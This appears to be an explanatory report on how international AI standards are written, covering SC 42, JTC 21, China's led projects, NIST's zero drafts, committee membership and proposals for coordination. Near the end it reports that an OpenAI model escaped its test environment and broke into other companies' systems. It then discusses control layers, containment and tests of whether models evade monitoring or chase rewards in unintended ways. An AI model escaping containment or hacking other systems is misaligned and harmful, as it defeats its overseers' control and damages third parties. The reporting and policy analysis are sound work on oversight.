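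Suppose a standard lists 20 facts that a developer should publish about its training data. If American developers already publish 18 of them and a Brazilian competitor publishes 6, the Brazilian company would need to add 14, compared with 2 for the Americans. The list may still be a good one, but because trade rules encourage governments to base regulations on international standards, it could become law in countries that had no part in writing it.

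### One vote per country

Each country has one vote in SC 42 and one in ITU, so the United States has no more voting power than Kenya. EU countries vote separately and together have far more votes than the United States or China. If 30 P-members vote on an enquiry draft, any 11 of them can block it.

A government or company that wants more influence than its one vote provides has to shape the text before the ballot. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, explains that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy submit it. The closer the standard is to that policy, the more easily they can comply.

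Early decisions in standards committees can last for years. An expert who works in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the ISO definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it under the AI Act. JTC 21 was also considering seven ISO/IEC texts with named editors, six of whom worked for companies, including two at Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory relies partly on anonymous interviews, but the Commission confirmed in writing that the ISO and AI Act definitions of risk differ.

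### China and its 78 projects

On 24 November 2026 China's State Administration for Market Regulation, the agency in charge of standards, announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 for sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The administration recruits leading companies and research institutions for the foundational projects and coordinates 15 Chinese technical bodies for the sector standards.

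China also has nearly 400 experts registered in the AI work of ISO and IEC, according to *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式 AI 治理国际标准提案*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Of these registrations, 155 are in SC 42 and cover all its working groups, though the Chinese term suggests that someone in two groups may be counted twice.

A country usually leads a project by having its national body propose it and nominate the project leader, who often also edits the text. The leader can influence the scope, prepare the first draft and suggest answers to comments. Other countries' experts can still rewrite the draft, and the leading country gets no extra vote. Leading a project also doesn't guarantee that it will produce a published standard or that any company will use it.

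According to the Chinese science reporter 付 (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, the total of 78 includes both finished standards and work in progress. ISO/IEC 5259-4, on data quality, came out in 2024. A standard on AI models for running smart cities, which involves experts from 16 countries, has only recently become an official project.

At the same press conference, the deputy head of a Chinese standards institute said that EU institutions had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. This status is much weaker than a presumption of conformity, and JTC 21 is writing its own standard on data governance.

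China and several other countries are writing a guide to the risks of generative AI, and China describes it as the first proposal for an international standard on governing the technology. The guide appears to be the project that SC 42 lists as TS 25568, a Technical Specification, which was at an early stage in November 2025. Judging by its title, it will offer guidance, so companies may get advice from it but few if any requirements. SC 42 had other projects on generative AI at the time, including one on testing text-generating systems, so whether this one is the first depends on what counts as governance.

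China can also spread its standards outside international committees. Its government is having 78 national standards, separate from the 78 international ones, translated into 12 languages. A foreign government could adopt a translated standard without a vote in ISO or IEC. WAICO's 37 members would be an obvious audience if the organisation takes up its role of harmonising standards.

AI is one part of China's wider effort in international standards. 24 Chasa's *Китай е ръководил изготвяне на 214 международни стандарта*, a Bulgarian newspaper report based on Chinese state media figures, credits China with leading the drafting of 214 ISO and IEC standards in all fields and making 288 new proposals between January and August 2026. China also took over the chair and secretariat of 14 technical committees. A secretariat sends out documents and organises ballots, so running one gives a country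 more lasting influence than leading a single project.

### The United States and its zero drafts

US policy is for companies and other private organisations to lead standardisation. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, which the Biden administration published in July 2024, calls the federal government "just one among many participants". The plan sorts subjects by urgency and readiness for standardisation. The top group includes terminology, testing methods, ways to show where digital content came from, and documentation of AI systems and data.

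On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI. The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In May 2026 the administration also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises NIST, as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the group would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and listed promoting American AI technology among its aims.

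The work changed less than the names did. The consortium has six task groups. One restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, and another works on bias, misinformation and leaks of sensitive information in generative AI. The four subjects that NIST first offered for its main standards project, the AI Standards Zero Drafts pilot, all come from the top group in the Biden-era plan.

A zero draft is a detailed text that NIST prepares before a standards body starts work. NIST began the pilot in March 2025 to speed up standardisation and involve people who rarely take part in it. The process has five steps:

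1. NIST proposes subjects and asks which are most urgent, how broad each should be and what existing material to use.
2. It chooses a subject and publishes an outline.
3. After collecting comments on the outline, it writes a full first draft.
4. It revises the draft in further rounds of comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a formal standard.

NIST chose two of the four subjects. The first full draft, on public documentation of AI models and datasets, came out in July 2026, about 16 months after the pilot began. It lists the fields a developer should or could fill in. NIST accepted comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last. The other text, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline at the end of July.

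Experts in a standards body could start from a complete text, which might save them much of the drafting. They would still have to comment and vote within the usual periods, and NIST expects them to make changes. The pilot will save time overall only if the standards body avoids more work than NIST spent on the draft.

The draft on testing will also not focus on specific test methods, which are the hardest part. NIST plans a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements. Two laboratories could both follow it and still get different scores for the same model, as the Network's institutes did.

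Anyone can comment on NIST's drafts by email without joining a national body or paying a fee, and NIST publishes the comments. This process is far more open than that of JTC 21, whose working documents are confidential. The consortium, which also contributes to the drafts, is less transparent. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. Organisations need relevant technical expertise to join the consortium and must sign a research agreement with NIST.

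A government agency that chooses the subject of a standard and writes the first draft has a considerable advantage, even in a system led by private organisations. In his presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, head of the NIST group in charge of the project, calls it an effort "explicitly meant to feed into formal standards development". The American and Chinese strategies therefore start in a similar way, but NIST then gives its text to an independent body, while the Chinese agency continues to coordinate the organisations that lead its projects.

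### The United Kingdom and its AI Standards Hub

The UK's strategy is to help more British people and organisations take part in setting AI standards. *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from Boris Johnson's government, announced the AI Standards Hub as a pilot that would increase the country's contribution to global AI standards. The Alan Turing Institute, which does AI research, BSI, the national standards body, and the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, run the hub together. It has a database of standards and publishes research, including surveys of the field and analyses of what is missing.

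Oxford Information Labs' *AI Standards Hub pilot evaluation report* (2023) found that nearly 70 per cent of survey respondents agreed the Hub was already helping the British AI community to influence and engage with standards. This figure reflects the opinions of people who had dealt with the Hub and doesn't show how many of them later joined a committee or changed the text of a standard.

The government was still paying for work on the Hub in 2025. Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of public contracts, lists a research and consultancy contract worth up to £50,000 that ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The National Physical Laboratory has since opened a Centre for AI Measurement, which will help organisations identify and reduce risks early, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*.

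Britain had its clearest influence on a standard by writing its own text first. ETSI based EN 304 223 on the British government's code of practice, so Britain, though outside the EU, supplied much of the basis for a standard that applies across it.

### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who claimed to be involved, and found 143. It also examined three national committees that decide how their countries vote.

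| Committee | Members | Companies and consultancies | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 identified | 55% | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Total not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Fewer organisations than the branches of Philips on the committee |

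In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a survey of JTC 21's own members in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is very different from Corporate Europe Observatory's finding, but the two may be compatible. Of the 143 people, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 from companies and 24 from consultancies. If the consultants called themselves independent in the survey, 62 per cent of the 143 would fall outside industry. The survey results are on a platform closed to the public, so outsiders cannot check how the consultants answered.

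Neither count measures how much people do. An officer in one national AI committee told the campaign group that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A company with offices in several countries can also join several national bodies. Another expert described a meeting where people from seven countries all supported the same view and turned out to have the same line manager. ISO treated them as seven separate experts, each acting in a personal capacity.

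International committees seem less balanced than European ones, although the evidence is thin. The campaign group cites a 2004 study of ISO in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. It found nothing more recent for ISO and IEC, but people who work in both systems told it that JTC 21 is more diverse than SC 42.

Figures for developing countries are scarcer still. ITU reports that many delegations from the Global South lack the money and time to take part, as do small companies and civil society groups, while staff of the largest technology companies put in up to 80 hours a week, though this is more plausible for a team than for one person. Giving each country one vote only partly compensates for this. A national body that has never sent an expert can vote against a draft at the enquiry stage, but by then others have chosen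 the subject, the definitions and most of the wording. Kenya was in a similar position in the Network's language test.

### What it costs to take part

SC 42 held two plenary meetings in 2025, one in April and one in Sydney from 20 to 24 October. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) had promised a full report from Sydney, but none of its contributors could attend, so the November edition relied on the meeting documents.

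Attending standards meetings is expensive even for organisations with public funding. According to the Commission, the EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its standards work in all fields. ISO's *European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)* lists 12 ISO committees in which the confederation can take part, including SC 42. If each committee met twice a year and one person's flights and hotel cost €3,000 per meeting, travel would cost €72,000 a year, about a fifth of the grant. This estimate excludes the cost of paying staff to read drafts and of attending European meetings.

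Participants spend time between meetings reading comments on drafts. Members sent more than 1,300 comments on one draft of JTC 21's risk management standard and more than 1,100 on a draft of the quality management standard. A consumer group that wants to protect one clause has to follow how the committee handles the comments on it, often over several meetings. Galvagna found in 2023 that most experts she interviewed considered the barriers to civil society participation, including time, prohibitive.

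People who don't attend committee meetings have to buy the draft standards. If all five unfinished standards for the AI Act cost as much as the German edition of the cybersecurity draft, a small company would pay about €750 to read them, and would have to pay again for the final versions. A multinational would hardly notice the expense, but a company with three employees might put off buying the drafts and miss the period when its comments could still change them.

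### Remedies so far

The EU has gone furthest in funding participation. On average, it gives about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses, for their work on standards in all fields. These organisations can take part in European technical work but have no vote. Their influence in JTC 21 varies. The environmental coalition mostly monitors the work, while the consumer association has experts in every working group.

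Small Business Standards, the organisation for small companies, has no vote, but it chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286, the first standard cited under the AI Act. In October 2025 the group agreed unanimously on the draft it sent to public enquiry. The chair, or convenor, judges whether a working group has reached consensus, so the post can matter more than a final vote.

The task group on inclusiveness, which JTC 21 set up in January 2023, publishes the newsletter and surveyed the members. But the pressure to finish the standards has made inclusion harder. In September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC paused new proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request. JTC 21 had already decided to give lower priority to projects on topics such as ethics training, in which civil society groups had a particular interest. The emergency drafting groups set up in October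 2025 also gave newcomers little opportunity to take part.

SC 42 has made smaller changes. Canada proposed ways to make joining the work easier, and in 2025 the committee surveyed its members on how they recruit and keep experts. It is also preparing a handbook on ISO/IEC 42001 for small companies, which may help them use the standard but gives them no say in its content. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, the president of ISO and a senior ITU official promised to help developing countries participate more fairly, but announced no budget or target, according to City News Service's account (2025).

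### Do rivals write rival standards?

One explanation for overlapping standards is that China, the United States and Europe each promote their own. If rivalry were the main cause, the three should struggle to agree on a text in SC 42, and competing documents should come from opposing sides.

ISO/IEC 42001 fits this explanation badly. A Microsoft employee edited it in a committee chaired by a vice-president at Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. It passed with the support of at least two-thirds of the voting P-members. SC 42's ballots are not public, so outsiders cannot confirm that both China and the United States voted for it. But according to an expert who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, American interests and large technology companies later pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the standard for the AI Act. They would hardly have done so if they regarded it as a Chinese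 text.

Similarly, to get its project for a guide to generative AI risks approved, China needed votes and experts from other countries, some of which compete with it in AI.

European countries also accepted the international text while writing their own. In 2025 the members of JTC 21 voted 21 to none, with five abstentions, for adopting ISO/IEC 42001 directly. They wrote a separate quality management standard because the Commission had ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. According to the campaign group, the dispute over which text to use delayed work on the European standard by more than a year, and some of its interviewees suspected companies of deliberate delay. Even if they were right, the companies' motive was commercial, and they were opposing a European law whichever country they came from.

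Rival countries agree more easily on standards that require little of them. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so China and the United States can both support it without changing any policy. A common limit on bias in hiring software would be much harder to agree on.

Many overlaps also arise between allies or within one organisation. The three documents on AI cybersecurity came from bodies that share European members, and some projects overlap within IEEE and within ITU.

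Rivalry played a part in at least one case. When the European Commission requested standards for the AI Act, it left out ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become too powerful there. ETSI wrote its own AI security standard anyway. If the Commission had asked ETSI to write the Act's cybersecurity standard, or to work on it with CEN and CENELEC, European developers might now have one text to follow instead of two.

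## Proposals for better coordination and the case for keeping several bodies

A coordinator with authority over ETSI, CEN and CENELEC could have told them to write one cybersecurity text for AI instead of two. Since 2024, researchers, business groups, scientists and AI companies have proposed ways to coordinate such work worldwide. Some want stronger central coordination, while others would keep the existing bodies and divide the work between them more clearly.

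### The argument for a central coordinator

The argument has three premises: duplicate standards are costly, they arise because the bodies' mandates overlap, and a coordinator could remove them.

The evidence on how divergent rules burden companies is mostly testimony. ICC's *Harmonised AI standards to reduce fragmented global rules* (2025) lists closed markets among the harms and describes small companies as the worst affected, but it gives no figures. Several of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed felt overwhelmed by the number of documents available. How much extra work a company faces depends on whether the documents conflict. Suppose a firm needs 100 working days to meet one standard. Two more that cover the same ground without contradicting it might take 15 days each, mostly for reading them and rearranging the evidence, bringing the total to 130 days. If each calls for a different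 test, they might take 60 days each, bringing the total to 220.

Overlapping mandates explain only some of the duplication. They account for much of the overlap between SC 42 and ITU, but EU countries wrote EN 18286 because ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit their law. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave an example from hiring. Under the American four-fifths rule, a selection rate for one group that is below 80 per cent of another's may indicate discrimination. Software that invites 50 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women to interview passes, because 41 is 82 per cent of 50. According to the interviewee, using a standard built on this rule would be illegal in the UK. A coordinator could merge two committees but could not remove the differences between countries' equality laws. It would also have no authority over consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, which write similar documents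 without any official mandate.

A coordinator could remove duplication only if the bodies obeyed it. Finlay points to aviation, where governments agreed in 1944 to create the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It replaced differing national rules with one global framework and, in her account, contributed to a dramatic fall in accident rates. But airlines need to land in other countries, so every government gained from common rules at once. AI companies need common rules less, because their chatbots do not have to connect to one another. Even ICAO lets countries depart from its standards if they give notice.

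The history of the internet is less encouraging for a central body. ISO tried to write the internet's standards but had little success, because companies and engineers supported newer organisations such as the IETF. Roberts and Ziosi don't conclude that newcomers should replace ISO in AI. Internet companies had to agree on protocols for their products to work, but AI safety standards mostly protect other people, so companies have weaker reasons to write good ones without outside pressure. An official mandate therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the resulting standards.

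### What several bodies offer

Small groups can work faster. Independent experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose models in ten months, while a formal standard can take three years. Roberts and Ziosi heard that attempts to include more people had slowed standards committees further, because newcomers joined halfway and reopened questions that the others had almost settled. A single body for everyone would have this problem on the largest scale. But fast procedures give fewer people the chance to find a flaw or notice that a company has written a rule in its own favour.

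Specialisation is a weaker argument for keeping several bodies, because a central body could put its specialists in subcommittees, as JTC 1 does. ITU's telecom engineers know things about networks that a general AI committee does not, which is a reason to have more than one committee but little reason for those committees not to share a common authority.

Rival methods are useful while nobody knows which test is best. In the Network's pilot, for example, the British and American prompts for the same benchmark suited different purposes, which a single prescribed prompt would have hidden. But somebody has to compare the methods and drop the worse ones. Standards bodies rarely have a reason to withdraw a document when another organisation has a better one, especially if they earn money from it.

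Having several bodies also protects against capture and deadlock. Roberts and Ziosi describe companies that place experts in several national committees at once, and this influence would matter more if a single body decided everything. If SC 42 had been the only place to write AI standards, opponents of stricter rules could have blocked a text for the AI Act there, and the EU would have had no other committee to turn to. But a firm that meets resistance in one body can also take its text to a more accommodating one, a practice known as forum shopping.

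These arguments are strongest for new test methods, where mistakes are likely and a committee may need to change its mind. They are weak for vocabulary, because people learn little from having two definitions of a term such as data poisoning.

### Letting the market lead, or dividing the work

The ICC wants companies and governments to put global, industry-driven standards ahead of national or regional ones. Its eight recommendations include asking governments to use existing standards in their laws and tenders, and to help companies take part through funding, incentives and training. This would not require a new organisation, and it would reduce duplication because buyers and regulators would keep asking for the same few standards.

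The strongest objection to market-led alignment is that industry already has the most seats and may prefer standards that don't protect people outside it. The Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001 largely because it lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The ICC complains that some participants use standards to advance policy agendas at the expense of technical quality, but the AI Act's standards are meant to support the policy set in that law. Market-led alignment could work well for terminology, documentation and management systems, and less well for limits on harm to third parties.

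Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work by how settled a subject is. ISO, IEC and ITU would concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice is established, and write standards on processes and management that can remain useful as the technology changes. Safety institutes and consortia with more technical staff would handle "leading-edge" matters, such as how to test the newest models. For example, a standard might require a developer to test for harmful bias and record the results, while the test itself would be in a separate specification that a smaller group could revise every few months.

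Some of the necessary connections exist through the liaisons that MLCommons and the Partnership on AI have with SC 42. But Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' ties to standards bodies appeared weak. They also found that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the standards bodies and more active in the consortia.

That absence leads to the main objection, which is that moving the detailed test to a consortium could let companies write the part that matters most to them, since it often decides whether a product passes, while the countries in SC 42 vote on the general part. Safety institutes would pose less of this risk than consortia. Europe has a further difficulty because the Commission checks a fixed text before citing it. If an outside group could change the test every few months, the Commission would have to repeat its check or give a presumption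 of conformity to something it had not read. Roberts and Ziosi also studied only fairness in large language models, an unusually political subject, and do not claim that their case represents all of AI.

### Safety institutes as standards writers

Government institutes could also write standards themselves. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they combine technical staff, international contacts and the credibility of a public body. Unlike ISO and IEC, they also don't depend on selling documents. The paper compares three possible groups by responsiveness (how fast they can write and revise), legitimacy (how widely others would accept the result) and expertise.

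| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration: ten countries and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models | The Network published testing guidance in July 2026, without thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents | China remains outside the Network |
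| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside | SC 42 grew from 39 participating members to 45 by 2025 |

The scores are judgements, and some look doubtful now. The paper rates SC 42 low on expertise because its members are general standards organisations. But those organisations appoint specialists, and China alone has filled 155 places in the committee's working groups. The high score for the Seoul group's responsiveness also looks generous. The Network took about 20 months from its first meeting to produce joint guidance, within the usual range for a formal standard, although it also ran three testing exercises in that time.

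The paper treats the groups as complementary. The Seoul countries could write a text quickly and submit it to SC 42 for others to discuss and approve. NIST's zero drafts follow a similar route, except that one government writes the text. Within SC 42, an institute can only advise its national body or have an employee nominated as an expert, and most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to do either.

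The strongest objection is that the institutes belong to governments, whose political priorities change. A standard that depends on cooperation between the institutes would be vulnerable to disputes like the one in September 2026 over British access to American models. Politics is an even greater obstacle to a common text with China. The paper expected political backing for such a text to emerge around the Paris summit, but China signed the summit's declaration and the United States did not.

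### A link to the United Nations

Finlay proposes linking the Network's work with the UN scientific panel, so that the choice of what to measure and how reflects more than the priorities of the Network's ten members. She does not set out a procedure. In the simplest version, the institutes would send the panel their results, and the panel would identify harms or languages that the institutes have neglected. Neither side would have to change its rules.

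She compares this to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. But the panel could not supply the AI equivalents, since its mandate is to summarise evidence, not prescribe policy. Linking the panel to the Network could also make measurement more political. Some Network members might withhold results if a UN body discussed them in public. An informal exchange would avoid much of this risk but give countries outside the Network little influence.

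### Accepting foreign tests

Under mutual recognition, countries keep their own rules but accept tests from each other's laboratories. The EU and the United States have had such an agreement since 1998, covering telecommunications equipment and other products. For AI, a laboratory in Singapore could test a company's hiring software against the EU's requirements and issue a certificate that European authorities accept. The company would still have to meet both Singapore's and the EU's rules, but it could deal with a single laboratory.

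Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessment bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to do the work of European ones, if they meet equivalent conditions. Mutual recognition would have a modest effect at first, because most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III assess their own systems and so have no outside certificate for another country to recognise.

The strongest objection to mutual recognition comes from the Network's own results. Singapore found the error in its first maths score because two other institutes had run the same test. Mutual recognition is meant to avoid repeating tests, so it would remove the comparison that exposed the mistake. Governments would need to agree on detailed methods first and then keep repeating a sample of the tests. A narrow product, such as software that reads one type of medical scan, would be a better place to start than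 a chatbot.

### Containment failures and the White House accord

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, among others. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the American response. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that calls for four layers of control:

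1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that any faults are put right.

The six companies promised to meet regularly to work out safety standards, which adds another group of standards writers. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. One auditor might read a company's written policies, while a second might spend weeks trying to get a different company's model out of its test environment. Both companies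 could truthfully report passing an independent audit.

Some signatories regard the accord as a first step. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Critics want legal liability and regulation instead. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, although the agreement relies on outside auditors.

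Two weeks later, more than 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter that rejected voluntary commitments as insufficient. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they want an international body to set standards for containment, which means keeping a model inside its test environment. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents that would eventually become public. Developers would first run frontier models on computers with no connection to outside networks, under independent oversight. The signatories asked organisations that build or test models capable of hacking to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments.

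Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has floated a more ambitious "technology stability board", according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026). It would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and handle incident reports. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

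The most serious objection to the scientists' plan is that the incidents may be ordinary security failures. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and attributes the incidents mainly to poor engineering. The signatories accept part of this, calling some cases "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, 2026). If known practices would have prevented the break-ins, companies mainly need to follow them, and a new body might only restate them.

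The objection is weaker against the registry. Careless mistakes are worth reporting too, because other companies may be making them, and few countries have reliable channels for sharing such reports. Existing standards also leave a gap, since ISO/IEC 27090 mainly covers attacks on AI systems and includes little on attacks by them. SC 27 or ETSI could fill that gap without a new organisation, though neither could make a company report an incident.

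### Agreed limits on capability

The scientists' plan concerns how developers contain a model. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable a model may become before its developer shows that certain safeguards work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* explains that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, without knowing whether its rivals were applying comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wants limits that can move as safety techniques improve. To pass the first one, a developer would have to show that people can monitor the model adequately.

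The main yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next, then over *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures over time as a first step. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the disclosure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and called perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

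Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in loss as a limit. The first is that it reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks, and can make it much more capable without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures Kaplan gave for OpenAI's models, next to their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI:

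| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

Kaplan's other two drawbacks are that developers could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it, and that they might rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in unintended ways if the tasks are badly designed. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of manipulation. A developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its perplexity would understate its ability.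 Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and easier to check than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

Pachocki himself had acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one company splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 1.5. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would also need to use the same passages and keep them out of the training data. An outside laboratory could hold the passages, as long as the developers gave it access to their raw pretrained models.

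Kaplan would combine several measures: benchmarks on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up AI research, auditors who work inside the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. This combination captures more of what makes a model dangerous, but benchmark scores bring back the disagreements over prompts and attempts that the Network's institutes ran into. The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests, since OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. The GPT-4.5 example shows that a limit on loss alone would not work, but OpenAI did not propose one.

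A limit would also have to account for competitors who refuse it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If that is right, the United States could slow its own companies without an agreement with China, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. The estimate is most relevant to delaying releases. Restricting computing power would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it.

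### Who must agree and what two years could bring

| Proposal | Who must agree | What it could plausibly deliver by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Market-led alignment | Companies that send experts; governments that cite the standards | More use of existing standards in tenders and contracts |
| Division between standards bodies and test builders | SC 42's members and each partner organisation | Closer liaisons, perhaps a process standard that refers to outside tests |
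| Standards from the safety institutes | The Network's ten members | A common method for testing agents; shared thresholds are unlikely |
| A US–China text | Both governments | At best, an outline for responding to incidents |
| Link between the Network and the UN panel | The panel and the institutes | Shared evidence on what to measure |
| Mutual recognition | The governments concerned, often with their legislators | A trial for one narrow type of product |
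| International containment body | Governments, above all that of the United States | A voluntary incident registry; a treaty body is unlikely |
| White House accord | Six companies, which have signed | Outside audits, with criteria that may differ |
| Capability limits | The leading developers, and governments if the limits are to bind | A common way to measure loss; voluntary limits |

Earlier efforts are a reason for caution about the right-hand column. The Council of Europe's convention did not enter into force within two years, nor did any European AI standard get from request to citation that quickly.

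The proposals that need the fewest signatures could still reduce duplication if their supporters used each other's work. The six companies in the accord need criteria for their outside auditors, and they could adopt the Network's guidance on benchmark tests, without government approval, instead of writing their own. However, the guidance does not cover agents or safeguards, so auditors would still lack an agreed method for the failure that prompted the accord, a model getting out of its test environment.
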